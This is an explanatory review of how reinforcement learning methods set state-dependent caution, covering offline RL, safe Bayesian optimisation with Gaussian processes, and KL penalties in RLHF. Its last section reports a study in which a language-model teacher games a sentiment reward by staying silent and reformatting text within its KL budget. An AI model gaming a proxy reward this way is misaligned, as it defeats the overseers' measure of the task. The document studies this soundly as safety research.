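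On eight simulated tasks, with five random seeds each, their method had the best overall balance of reward and cost, and it oscillated much less than an earlier multiplier network. They also mapped the multipliers in a robot obstacle-avoidance task. With their method, κ(s) rose around the obstacles as the robot's speed increased, since a faster robot needs more distance to brake. The earlier network's multipliers became almost uniformly high at high speeds, so its state-dependent coefficient was in effect a global one.

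A multiplier can also indicate how safe a state is. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025), a paper on autonomous driving, uses its multiplier κ(s) this way and treats it as infinite above a threshold that the designers chose.

The strictest limit would be d = 0, but Zhang and colleagues use d = 0.1 in every state to avoid excessive caution. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1 and γ is 0.99, so this permits a 10 per cent chance of one unsafe step now, or one certain unsafe step about 230 steps ahead. The limit is easy to interpret, but it is still one global number. It also doesn't account for stakes, because slight and serious breaches have the same cost.

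### From ensemble spread to a state-dependent expectile

It is also possible to compute the restraint for each state from an uncertainty score. Upadhyay (2026), in *UNIQ*, a single-author preprint, does this by modifying implicit Q-learning (IQL). IQL avoids guessing the value of untried actions by learning a state value V(s) from recorded actions alone. V(s) is an *expectile* of their Q-values. Training weights an error by τ when Q is above V and by 1 − τ when Q is below it, so τ = 0.5 gives the average, while a τ close to 1 approaches the best recorded action. A lower τ therefore means more caution. IQL uses the same τ everywhere, and UNIQ calculates one for each state:

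1. Train three value networks at τ = 0.7 and take the standard deviation of their predictions, σ(s). (UNIQ also trains networks at 0.5 and 0.9, mainly as a diagnostic.)
2. On a held-out fifth of the data, measure the gap between V(s) and r + γV(s′) for each record. Take the 90th percentile of these gaps, q̂, and recompute it every 5,000 training steps.
3. Divide to get the uncertainty score, u(s) = σ(s)/q̂.
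4. Set τ(s) = 0.5 + (τ_max − 0.5)/(1 + exp(5(u(s) − 1))).

With τ_max = 0.9, the expectile is about 0.90 at u = 0, 0.70 at u = 1 and 0.50 at u = 2.

Dividing by q̂ is meant to make scores comparable between tasks whose values differ in size. The conformal guarantee applies to the held-out gaps, not the spread between networks, so it does not carry over to u(s). The scaling also makes the expectile least cautious early in training, when the estimates are worst. The value networks fit badly at that stage, so q̂ is large, u(s) is close to zero and τ(s) is near its maximum. Upadhyay links this effect to the learning curve on hopper-medium-replay, a dataset recorded while a hopper policy was training, where the score stayed low until about 700,000 of the 1,000,000 training steps.

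UNIQ also adds caution in its Bellman updates, where it replaces V(s′) with V(s′) − κσ(s′), much as MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward. This term uses the raw spread, which q̂ has not rescaled, so κ still depends on the scale of the estimator. Upadhyay applied the same κ to four tasks, with the following scores.

| κ | Halfcheetah-medium | Hopper-medium | Hopper-medium-replay | Walker2d-medium |
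|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 58.1 | 82.5 |
| 0.5 | 45.4 | 47.7 | 47.5 | 77.4 |
| 1.0 | 45.8 | 54.9 | 13.7 | 77.4 |
| 2.0 | 44.5 | 50.1 | 16.7 | 69.8 |

At κ = 1.0, UNIQ scored 77.4 on walker2d-medium and 13.7 on hopper-medium-replay. Upadhyay therefore set κ separately for each task, using 0 for two of the nine datasets in the main experiment and 0.5 for the other seven. Upadhyay reports choosing these values from held-out data rather than from trials in the simulator. With these settings, UNIQ averaged 85.2 over three seeds, against 81.6 for IQL, and beat IQL on all nine datasets by 0.1 to 8.1 points. EDAC, which uses a much larger ensemble, averaged 92.9.

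The evidence that the adaptive part caused the improvement is weak. The tests that remove or change components use one seed, and two rows that appear to describe the same setting (κ = 0, with everything else unchanged) give 74.7 and 82.5 on walker2d-medium. A version with a single value network, which has no spread and therefore no adaptation, averaged 59.1 over the four tasks, almost the same as the full method's 59.4.

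The full method's scores are also inconsistent. It scored 59.3 on hopper-medium-replay in these tests, but 101.6 in the main table. If 59.3 were one of the three seeds averaged in the main table, the other two would have to average about 123, higher than any score in that table. Shorter training runs could explain the gap, but Upadhyay does not mention any. On the other three tasks, the full method's scores are identical to those for κ = 1.0 in the table above, although the caption lists κ as 0.5. The sensitivity to κ on hopper-medium-replay looks more reliable, since the score collapsed at both 1.0 and 2.0.

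### Learning every level of caution at once

In *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022) trained one network to output Q(s,a,δ), a lower bound that the true value should exceed with probability at least 1 − δ. A smaller δ gives a lower, more cautious estimate, so the level of caution can be chosen while the agent is acting.

Where states and actions are few enough to count, the basic deduction in each Bellman update is

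κ √(log(1/δ) / n(s,a)),

where n(s,a) is the number of times the dataset contains action a in state s. (The paper writes α for κ.) Reducing δ from 0.5 to 0.01 multiplies the deduction by about 2.6, which is the same effect as having 6.6 times fewer records of that action. In larger problems, Hong and colleagues could not estimate counts for individual actions well enough, so they estimated how often the dataset visits each state. They then used these estimates to make CQL's penalty stronger in rarely visited states.

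While acting, the agent keeps a probability for each of several values of δ. These probabilities are meant to favour the values of δ whose Q-values are most consistent with the rewards received so far. δ therefore varies over time but not from state to state, and the variation between states comes from the counts.

The method was tested offline on 17 Atari games with five seeds, using samples of another agent's training records. Scores are scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and a standard agent trained online gets 100.

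| Data | CQL | δ fixed before play | δ adjusted during play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% random sample | 56.9 | 56.2 | 59.1 |
| 5% random sample | 105.7 | 105.9 | 110.1 |
| First 10% of the records | 65.8 | 64.7 | 77.8 |

With δ fixed, the penalty still varied with the state counts, but the scores were about the same as CQL's, so the gain came from adjusting δ during play. The gain is uncertain on the random samples, where the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap. It is clearer on the first 10 per cent of the records, which come from early, poor play. The interval there is 69.1 to 87.2, against 63.3 to 68.3 for CQL, but an ensemble method called REM reached 73.8.

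The method still has a coefficient κ, and the proof that the Q-values are lower bounds holds for "some" κ without giving its value. To test how much the choice of κ matters, Hong and colleagues built a small grid with walls, lava and a goal. The agent had a 30 per cent chance of moving in the wrong direction during data collection, but only 15 per cent in the test. CQL became too cautious once κ reached 0.2, but the adaptive agent did not, because it could raise δ after seeing that its estimates were too pessimistic.

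This shows reduced sensitivity when the world is safer than the data suggest. If the world were more dangerous, the agent might lower δ only after making some of the harmful mistakes that offline learning is meant to avoid.

### Which numbers disappeared and which appeared

| Method | Number replaced | Still to set | New numbers | Evidence on sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective state-adaptive regularisation (Luo and colleagues) | A fixed κ for all states | The old κ, as part of the upper limit | Starting and final n; return thresholds or another data filter | No sweep of n; final n differs for expert and maze data |
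| State-wise multipliers (Zhang and colleagues) | A single learned multiplier | Cost limit d, now for every state | Growth rate and maximum of ρ (1.01 and 5); multiplier learning rate; update interval | One set of values for eight tasks, with no sweep |
| UNIQ (Upadhyay) | IQL's fixed τ | The range of τ | κ; ensemble size; steepness of the mapping; percentile for q̂; size of the held-out set; recalculation interval | One κ did not suit all tasks |
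| Confidence-conditioned values (Hong and colleagues) | One level of caution chosen before use | κ | The set of δ values and the rule for updating their probabilities | Less sensitive to κ than CQL in one small grid |

Every method adds more numbers than it removes, but replacing a fixed κ with n or d can still make tuning easier, even though a global number remains. A fixed κ usually depends on the scale of the rewards. The width n is measured in standard deviations of the policy and d in expected unsafe steps, so a value of either that works on one task has some chance of working on another.

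The return thresholds transfer less well between robots. A threshold of 6,000 for halfcheetah isn't meaningful for a hopper, and choosing one requires knowing what counts as a good run on each robot. UNIQ's κ has the same weakness. Because τ(s) also depends on the ensemble's spread, a poor estimator can distort both forms of caution.

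## What does safe exploration with Gaussian processes show about local variance and a global multiplier?

Unlike an agent that learns offline, an agent doing *safe exploration* can try an action to find out whether it is safe, but a bad trial does harm. An engineer who tests new controller settings on a quadrotor may crash it, and a doctor who adjusts a brain stimulator may hurt the patient. The usual tool for such problems is *Bayesian optimisation*, a way to find a good setting for a system in few trials.

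Safe Bayesian optimisation is a good test of adaptive caution because a formula gives the uncertainty u at every setting, and a theorem gives a multiplier κ large enough to make the deduction κ × u safe. The usual symbols in this literature are β for κ and x for the setting that the agent tries.

### A mean and a standard deviation at every point

A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions. The user defines it mainly through a *kernel* k(x,x′), which sets how strongly the function's values at two settings vary together. Under the common squared exponential kernel, exp(−d²/2ℓ²), the correlation is close to 1 when the distance d between the settings is much smaller than the length scale ℓ, and falls towards 0 as d grows.

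After some noisy measurements, collected in a vector y, Gaussian-process regression gives a prediction μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for any setting:

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x,x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

K contains the covariances among the measured settings, k(x) contains those between x and the measured settings, and λ is the noise variance the user assumes. σ(x) is small near a measured setting and rises far from all measured settings to the value it had before any measurements.

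The measured values y do not appear in the second formula, so with a fixed kernel, σ depends on where the user has measured and not on the results. If the function turns out to vary much more sharply than the kernel implies, σ does not increase. The value of σ shows which settings are unfamiliar, but β has to account for how far off the prediction might be there.

### How SafeOpt expands from known safe settings

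The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Fiedler, Menn and colleagues, 2024) explains how it works.

1. Start with at least one setting that the user knows is safe.
2. Compute the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) for every candidate setting, and keep only the part that agrees with all earlier intervals.
3. Admit new settings to the safe set if the lower ends of the intervals show that they clear the safety threshold h.
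4. Within the safe set, find the settings that might be the best and those that might help to enlarge the set.
5. Try the most uncertain of these, add the measurement to the data and return to step 2.

In the version popular in robotics, step 3 admits a setting x if μ(x) − βσ(x) ≥ h. The original version also uses a limit L on how fast the function can change. It admits x′ if some setting x in the safe set has a lower bound of at least h plus L times the distance from x to x′.

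A simple example shows how β affects the safe set. Suppose the threshold is 0, the prior standard deviation is 1, and a single noiseless measurement gave the value 2. At a setting whose correlation with the measured one is ρ, the mean is 2ρ and the standard deviation is √(1 − ρ²). The robotics version classifies as safe every setting within 0.83 length scales of the measured one when β = 2, but only those within 0.20 when β = 10. Since each new trial has to come from the safe set, a large β can make exploration very slow or stop it.

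### The multiplier that the theorem requires

SafeOpt is safe if the true function f stays inside the intervals everywhere and at every step. Fiedler and colleagues use a result from a 2013 doctoral thesis by Abbasi-Yadkori, which ensures this with probability at least 1 − δ if

β = B + (R/√λ) × √(2 ln(det(I + K/λ)/δ)).

R limits the size of the noise, and the determinant grows as the user measures more varied settings. B is an upper limit on the *norm* of f, a number that measures how large and how rough f is under the chosen kernel. The user has to supply B.

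B affects β much more than δ does. If B = 10, δ = 0.01 and the assumed noise variance λ equals R², β is about 13 before the first measurement. Dividing δ by 100 raises β only to 14.3, while halving B lowers it to 8.

A function has a large norm if it changes a lot between settings that the kernel correlates strongly. For example, a function that equals 1 at one setting and −1 at another has a norm of at least 2 if the correlation between the settings is 0.5, at least about 4.5 if it is 0.9, and at least about 14 if it is 0.99. The same function has a different norm under a different kernel, so B has no meaning until the user has fixed the kernel.

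### What happens when the multiplier is wrong

Most implementations use a constant such as β = 2 instead of calculating β from the theorem. To test the effect of this, Fiedler and colleagues generated 100 functions of a single variable, each with a norm of exactly 10, and ran every version of the algorithm 10,000 times on each function. The version with the valid β is called *Real-β-SafeOpt*.

On one function, β = 2 led to at least one unsafe trial in 2,862 of the 10,000 runs. With the valid β and the true norm, no run was unsafe. With the assumed norm B set to 2.5, a quarter of the true norm, 1,338 runs were unsafe, although at δ = 0.01 there should have been about 100 at most.

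These counts match the worst of the 100 functions. The averages, also in the table, are much lower. Final performance is 0 per cent at the safety threshold and 100 per cent at the function's true maximum.

| Safety rule | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Runs that could not start exploring | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.62% | 1.93% | 88.75% |
| Valid formula, B = 2.5 (too low) | 0.86% | 13.38% | 3.16% | 88.76% |
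| Valid formula, B = 10 (correct) | 0 | 0 | 30.40% | 82.45% |
| Valid formula, B = 20 (too high) | 0 | 0 | 68.34% | 76.69% |
| LoSBO (described below) | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 90.90% |

With B = 2.5, an average of 0.86 per cent of runs are unsafe across the 100 systems, which is below the 1 per cent that δ allows. But in one of those systems 13 per cent of runs are unsafe, and a user tuning a single system may be tuning that one.

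Using the correct norm also has a drawback, since the formula was still stricter than it needed to be on these functions. Real-β-SafeOpt had no unsafe run in a million, when the theorem allowed 1 per cent. In 30 per cent of runs the formula was too strict for exploration to begin, and doubling B raised that share to 68 per cent. Some value between 2.5 and 10 might have worked better, but nobody could find it without watching for unsafe runs.

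Even with the correct norm, the algorithm can be unsafe if the kernel is wrong. When Fiedler and colleagues made the length scale four times too long, Real-β-SafeOpt became unsafe again. They report unsafe runs in 12.57 per cent of cases overall but in 943 of 10,000 for the worst function. These figures cannot both be right, because the worst function cannot have a lower rate than the average, but either is about ten times the rate that the theorem allows. The result fits the two-point example above, because a longer length scale raises the correlation between any two settings, so the same function has a larger norm and the old B is too low.

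### Why the norm is hard to know

The norm has several exact mathematical descriptions. For many kernels it is a weighted sum over the function's frequencies, with rapid oscillations counting most. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed these descriptions and found none that can be used to derive an upper limit on the norm from realistic prior knowledge. An engineer may know a motor's current limit, or roughly how much its speed changes when a gain goes up by 10 per cent, but neither fact gives a value for B.

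Finite data generally give only an underestimate of the true function's norm, as *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) points out. One can calculate the norm of the smoothest function that passes through the measurements, but the true function may have a spike between the measured settings. The paper estimates the norm from how the approximation improves as data accumulate, but it assumes noise-free and safe access to the function, and a user who could safely measure every setting would not need SafeOpt.

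Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, estimate the norm during the optimisation and give statistical guarantees for the estimate. They tested the method on simulated robots and a real inverted pendulum. But since the data alone cannot rule out a spike, any such guarantee must rest on a further assumption about which functions are plausible.

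Fiedler and colleagues object to picking a huge B for safety because nobody knows what counts as huge. A norm bound of 20 was twice the true norm in their experiment but may be far too low for another system. The table also shows the effect of guessing too high.

### Why trial and error is not available

In offline benchmarks, researchers try several values of κ and keep the best. In safe exploration, tuning β this way would mean lowering it until the system breaks its safety limit, which the method is meant to prevent. Fiedler and colleagues argue that if someone finds a good constant β by trial and error and then runs SafeOpt with it, the tuning counts as part of the algorithm, so the whole procedure is no longer safe.

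A few successful runs are also weak evidence that β is safe. With β = 2, about 96 per cent of runs in the experiment had no unsafe trial, so a single test on a random function would probably reveal no problem. Even on the worst function, a run had a 71 per cent chance of having no unsafe trial.

This matters less when failures do little harm. If a robot can fall over without damage, a few falls may be acceptable in exchange for faster learning, and β becomes an ordinary setting to tune. Fiedler and colleagues recommend other algorithms for that case.

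### Basing safety on a slope limit instead

Fiedler and colleagues' own proposal is *Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation* (LoSBO), which removes β from the safety rule. It assumes that the user knows two numbers. One is a *Lipschitz bound* L, the most that the function can change per unit of distance between settings. The other is E, the largest possible measurement error. After measuring y at setting x, the algorithm admits any x′ for which

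y − E − L × d(x,x′) ≥ h.

The proof takes two steps. The true value at x is at least y − E, and the true value at x′ can be lower than the true value at x by at most L × d(x,x′). If both assumptions hold, every trial is safe with certainty, not just with high probability.

Suppose a trial measures 5, the threshold is 3, E is 0.5 and L is 2 per unit of distance. Every setting within (5 − 0.5 − 3)/2 = 0.75 units then counts as safe. But if the true slope can reach 3, the value at the edge of this region may be as low as 4.5 − 2.25 = 2.25, which is below the threshold. The safety guarantee therefore requires L to be at least as large as the steepest true slope.

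LoSBO still uses the Gaussian process to choose which of the safe settings to try next. The value of β affects how well the search goes but cannot make a trial unsafe, so the user can tune it freely. In the experiments, LoSBO with β = 2, the value that had been unsafe in SafeOpt, had no unsafe runs and the best final performance in the table.

LoSBO still deducts κ × u, but the uncertainty score u is now the distance to a measured setting, and the multiplier κ is L. This distance does not depend on a kernel as σ does, and L is easier for an engineer to interpret than the norm because it has units such as degrees of temperature per unit of valve opening. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest deriving L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge in each case whether the assumption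 holds.

The comparison favours LoSBO in one respect, because the researchers calculated L from the true function, taking its steepest slope and adding 10 per cent. A real user would have to guess L, since estimating it from trials again requires trials that are already safe. The test was even-handed, as Real-β-SafeOpt received the same L as well as the true norm, but it covered only cases where the assumptions are right and didn't measure how often users get them right. The functions also had only one variable.

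A single L also has to cover the steepest part of the function. If the slope is 10 near a resonance and 1 everywhere else, the algorithm's steps in the flat regions are ten times smaller than necessary. Fiedler and colleagues note that the proof still works with noise limits that vary between settings, and with other limits on how far the function can fall over a given distance, but they do not test these. LoSBO also has no proof that it will eventually find the best setting it can safely reach, whereas SafeOpt does under its own assumptions.

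### Adjusting the multiplier from feedback

*Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (Zhang, Park and Simeone, 2023) instead allows some unsafe trials but controls how many. The method keeps SafeOpt's intervals but adjusts β after every trial. This online form of conformal prediction uses feedback on its past errors instead of held-out data, so new cases need not resemble old ones.

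The user chooses α, the largest acceptable share of unsafe trials, and the number of trials T. The algorithm keeps a running score Δ of how far it has exceeded its budget:

Δ_new = Δ + η × (err − α′).

Here err is 1 if the last trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η sets the size of the adjustments, and α′ is a slightly stricter version of α that depends on T and η. The score Δ then sets β, which is 0 when Δ is 0 or less, 0.67 when Δ is 0.5, and 1.96 when Δ is 0.95. Once Δ reaches 1, β is infinite, and the algorithm may choose only from the settings that the user knew were safe at the start.

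With T = 50, α = 0.3, η = 2 and Δ starting at 0, α′ is about 0.28. An unsafe trial raises Δ to 1.45, so the next trial must come from the initial safe set. If that trial is safe, Δ falls to 0.90 and β is 1.6. After another safe trial, Δ is 0.35 and β is 0.45.

No unsafe trial can happen while Δ is 1 or more, so Δ can never rise above 1 + η(1 − α′). This limits the number of unsafe trials, here to 15 out of 50, the 30 per cent that the user chose. The proof requires no assumptions about the function, the kernel or the norm. It would hold even if the Gaussian process were useless, because it relies on the retreat to the initial safe set. That retreat acts as a floor because it does not depend on σ.

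Noise in the safety measurements can make an unsafe trial look safe, so the version of the algorithm for noisy measurements counts a trial as unsafe unless its measured value clears the threshold by a margin. With T = 25, Gaussian noise and 90 per cent reliability, the margin is about 2.6 standard deviations of the noise. The share of unsafe trials then stays within α with probability at least 1 − δ, if the user knows an upper limit on how often large errors occur or can estimate one from noise samples.

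Zhang, Park and Simeone compared their method with SafeOpt on an artificial function, using a kernel whose length scale was three times too long. With α = 0.3, their method kept the running rate of unsafe trials within its 30 per cent budget throughout. SafeOpt is designed to avoid all unsafe trials, but its rate was above 30 per cent for much of the 50-trial run. Their method also found a slightly better setting, reaching 97.5 per cent of the best possible value against SafeOpt's 94.5 per cent.

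With the right kernel and a large enough norm bound, SafeOpt had no unsafe trials and reached about 83 per cent of the best value in 20 trials. The conformal method, with a budget of 10 per cent for unsafe trials, reached 84.5 per cent. Allowing unsafe trials therefore improved the result very little in this test when the assumptions held. The advantage of the conformal method is that its guarantee still holds when the assumptions fail.

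But the guarantee applies to the *share* of unsafe trials, and α cannot be zero. The unsafe trials may come early, and one that slightly misses the threshold counts the same as one that destroys the system. This suits one of the paper's tests, which recommends films and counts a rating below 4 out of 5 as unsafe, but not a quadrotor that cannot survive one crash. Unlike engineering reliability targets, α does not vary with the consequences of failure. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) uses the same update rule, and the user again chooses α and η.

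*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (Wei, Yi and colleagues, 2024) relaxes the safety requirement for another reason. In its test with 1,000 variables, SafeOpt could not expand from its starting points at all. Its method instead requires each individual trial to be safe with a chosen probability. If the safety function is a draw from the assumed Gaussian process, this probability fixes the multiplier. A probability of 90 per cent puts the safety bound 1.28 standard deviations below the mean. At 50 per cent the multiplier is 0, and below that the algorithm may add a multiple of σ to the mean and try settings it predicts are probably unsafe. The required probability replaces β as the global number, but unlike the conformal budget, its accuracy depends on the kernel.

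### Current practice

Most practical applications of safe Bayesian optimisation still set β to a constant such as 2 or 3, according to *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 110 papers that tuned controllers or robots on real hardware. Many also fix the kernel's parameters in advance, although it is not always clear how to choose them for an unknown function. One group cited in the review traced its safety violations to badly chosen kernel parameters. According to the review, constant values often invalidate the theoretical guarantees but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour. SafeOpt and its variants have tuned quadrotors, drive systems and walking robots in this way.

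Newer methods improve the intervals but still need assumptions. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) derives intervals for more general noise. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes*, tuned a motor's speed control without breaking its hard limits on electrical signals. They state that the guarantee depends on the kernel, its calibration and the assumptions about norm and noise.

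LoSBO has also been used on hardware, to tune a car's steering controller. Stenger and colleagues, two of whom helped develop LoSBO, concede that finding an upper bound on the slope "is not trivial" in practice, and suggest using a sensitivity analysis or a simulation.

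## Does uncertainty-based caution help when language models are trained on a learned reward?

A safe-exploration algorithm measures the true function at every trial, but language model training usually has no such check. The developer collects human judgements, fits a reward model to them, and then trains the language model against that proxy for hundreds or thousands of steps. The proxy becomes less reliable as the language model's responses drift away from the ones people judged, so caution should ideally increase with the drift.

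### One coefficient for every prompt

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It starts from a reference policy π₀, a language model that has already learned to imitate good responses. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt x, and the developer trains a reward model r(x,y) to score a response y. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is 1/(1 + exp(r(x,y₂) − r(x,y₁))). A reinforcement learning algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which changes the policy in small steps, then maximises the average of

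r(x,y) − κ log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)).

The second term averages to κ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. A language model writes one *token* (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The KL divergence of a whole response is the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

A single κ can be very hard to set. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) report in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that a fixed penalty became too small to matter once the agent found a high-reward strategy. When they raised κ enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything, so they replaced the penalty with a policy whose total divergence could not exceed a set budget.

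### How the penalty already varies by state

κ is the same everywhere, but the restraint varies with the reference policy's probabilities. If the reference policy gives a token probability p, choosing that token with certainty incurs a penalty of log(1/p), measured in nats. When the reference policy spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens, the penalty for settling on one of them is 4.6 nats. When it puts 99.9 per cent on a single token, the penalty for settling on any other is at least 6.9 nats.

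The same holds for robots, whose policies are often bell curves over actions. If the new policy and the reference policy have the same standard deviation σ₀ and their means differ by m, the divergence is m²/(2σ₀²). For a difference of 0.5, the divergence is 0.125 nats when σ₀ is 1 and 12.5 nats when σ₀ is 0.1. The KL penalty amounts to a penalty on the squared distance between the means, with a coefficient of κ/(2σ₀²) that changes from state to state.

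A reference policy can be spread out because the people it imitates act in different ways, or because it has too little data to predict what they would do. The KL penalty relaxes in both cases, whereas a rule that deducts κ × u(s,a) would tighten in the second. So if the reference policy is properly uncertain in unfamiliar situations, the KL penalty relaxes there when it should tighten.

### A theorem about unprecedented events

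Cohen and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised imitator. It assigns every computable model of the data a prior probability of 2 to the power of minus the model's program length in bits, so simpler models start with more weight. It then updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule on many actions from a trusted policy, such as that of randomly chosen people, and predicts the next action. An agent maximises a utility function U, subject to a limit on its divergence from the imitator's predictions.

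Suppose that an event E happens for the first time. Let K(·) be the length of the shortest program that computes something, and let ξ be the probability that the imitator gave to the history so far. Theorem 1 states that for any value v below the best achievable one, some policy achieves more than v while its divergence from the imitator stays below

Δ/log 2, where Δ = d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)

and d is a small constant. The proof has four steps.

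1. Take any model that the imitator considers, and build a twin. The twin makes the same predictions until E happens, and from then on it predicts the actions of a policy that achieves more than v.
2. The twin's program needs extra code to compute U, to recognise E and to search for the policy. This adds at most Δ bits, so the twin's prior probability is at least 2^−Δ times that of the original.
3. Until E happens, the two models make identical predictions. No amount of data can change the ratio between them.
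4. When E happens, at least a 2^−Δ share of the imitator's belief therefore rests on models that predict near-optimal behaviour. The agent can act on that share as if it were certain, and pays for this only once.

Adopting a behaviour to which the imitator assigns a one-in-a-billion probability adds about 21 nats to the KL divergence from the imitator. After a few steps, the imitator assigns a high probability to the behaviour continuing, so further steps add almost nothing.

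The bound does not depend on how long the agent acts or on the amount of training data. More demonstrations make first-time events more complicated, but the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A budget that rose with the logarithm of the data, as in the rule of Aouad and colleagues, would eventually be too loose if it served to rule out such behaviour. (Their rule has a different purpose, which is to limit the use of a noisy reward model.)

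The problem can remain even if the demonstrators would never behave in this way. Training an imitator makes the divergence of the demonstrators' trusted policy from the imitator small. This penalises the imitator heavily for ruling out actions the demonstrators take, but only lightly for allowing actions they never take. If the demonstrators never take an action and the imitator gives it a probability of 0.001, a policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the demonstrators.

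Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Cohen and colleagues show that under such a limit, only reward-maximising actions become more likely, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions to which the reference policy gives zero probability.

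The theorem has limits as a warning about current systems. It shows that a near-optimal policy with low KL divergence exists, but not that training would find it. It matters for safety only if near-optimal reward is a bad outcome, which Cohen and colleagues assume based on earlier work. For a budget of 20 nats, the bound implies a danger only if the extra code is no more than a few dozen bits long.

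### The teacher who stopped talking

To test whether something similar happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a language model to play a teacher in a conversation. The reference policy was Mixtral, an open-weight model without any reward training, which also wrote the student's lines. After each student line, a small sentiment classifier scored how positive the words were from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens, with a total budget of either 10 or 20 nats.

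With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and gets a reward of 0.5, and short turns fit more rewards into the conversation. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After those, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent used little more of the budget. The teacher also used part of the budget once to switch from double to single line spacing, which left room for even more turns. With 10 nats, it did not have enough budget to change the spacing and was silent less consistently.

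When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it chose the untrained Mixtral over the 10-nat agent 84.7 per cent of the time and over the 20-nat agent 88.7 per cent of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the empty turns were about as frequent at 10 nats and more frequent at 20, although the divergence per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence instead of the average per token. Even a small allowance of 0.1 nats per token adds up to 1,000 nats over 10,000 tokens.

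A budget of 10 nats is enough to make an event with a probability of one in 22,000 certain. Cohen and colleagues did not measure how often a teacher in a real conversation repeatedly says nothing to a student, but they doubt that it happens in even one in 22,000. The agent was therefore probably further from the human data than from the model of that data.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The proof requires the policy to be simple because it is optimal, but the silent policy was not simple for that reason. No unprecedented event triggered the change either. Cohen and colleagues discarded one of the four runs at 10 nats because the agent had not learned to earn much reward, so the results describe cases where optimisation succeeded.

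### An imitator that asks for help

Their remedy keeps the KL limit but uses a pessimistic imitator as the reference policy. Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda introduced this imitator in 2022, and it is related to Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent. The imitator ranks its models by their current probability and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and all the models ranked above it. It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any kept model assigns it.

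Suppose three models have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and α is 0.25. The imitator keeps the second, because 0.3 is more than 0.25 × 0.8, but drops the third, because 0.2 is less than 0.25 × 1. If the first model gives "reply" 0.9 and "wait" 0.1, and the second gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the imitator uses the lower value for each, 0.6 and 0.1. These add up to 0.7, and with the remaining probability of 0.3 the imitator asks a person what to do. With a smaller α, the imitator keeps more models and is more cautious.

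If the kept models include the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does, so a policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is within the same budget of the demonstrator. The imitator gives probability zero to anything the demonstrator would never do, so the KL budget still forbids it after an unprecedented event. Requests for help become rare, since the sum over all time of the cube of their probability is finite.

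The true model stays among the kept ones with probability at least 1 − δ if α is below δ times the true model's *prior* probability, which nobody knows. If the shortest program for the demonstrator had only 100 bits, α would have to be below about 10⁻³² for δ = 0.01. Choosing one coefficient for the agent's whole life therefore becomes a problem of choosing a prior over models of human behaviour.

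The method also has no practical version yet. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble might replace the set of kept models, but they hesitate to recommend this where catastrophe is possible without a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility.

### The opposite failure

Neural networks are often too confident in unfamiliar situations, which makes the KL penalty far too strong. Rudner, Lu and colleagues (*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, 2022) studied simulated robots that learn by trial and error while a KL penalty keeps them close to a policy learned from expert demonstrations. That reference policy was a neural network predicting the mean and standard deviation of the expert's action.

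Ordinary training fits the network to the demonstrations and does nothing to make it uncertain elsewhere. On a task where a robot hand opens a door, the predicted variance was fairly small along the expert's paths and fell almost to zero away from them. It kept falling as training went on.

The penalty pulls an action towards the reference mean with a force proportional to (a − μ₀)/σ₀². If the action is 0.5 from the mean, that ratio is 50 when σ₀ is 0.1 and 5,000 when σ₀ is 0.01. The pull is therefore strongest in states that the expert never visited, where the reference mean is little more than a guess. Rudner and colleagues found that this made learning slow and unstable. They argue that setting a minimum value for σ₀ would stop the force from growing so large but would not be enough, because the penalty would still pull the agent towards a bad guess.

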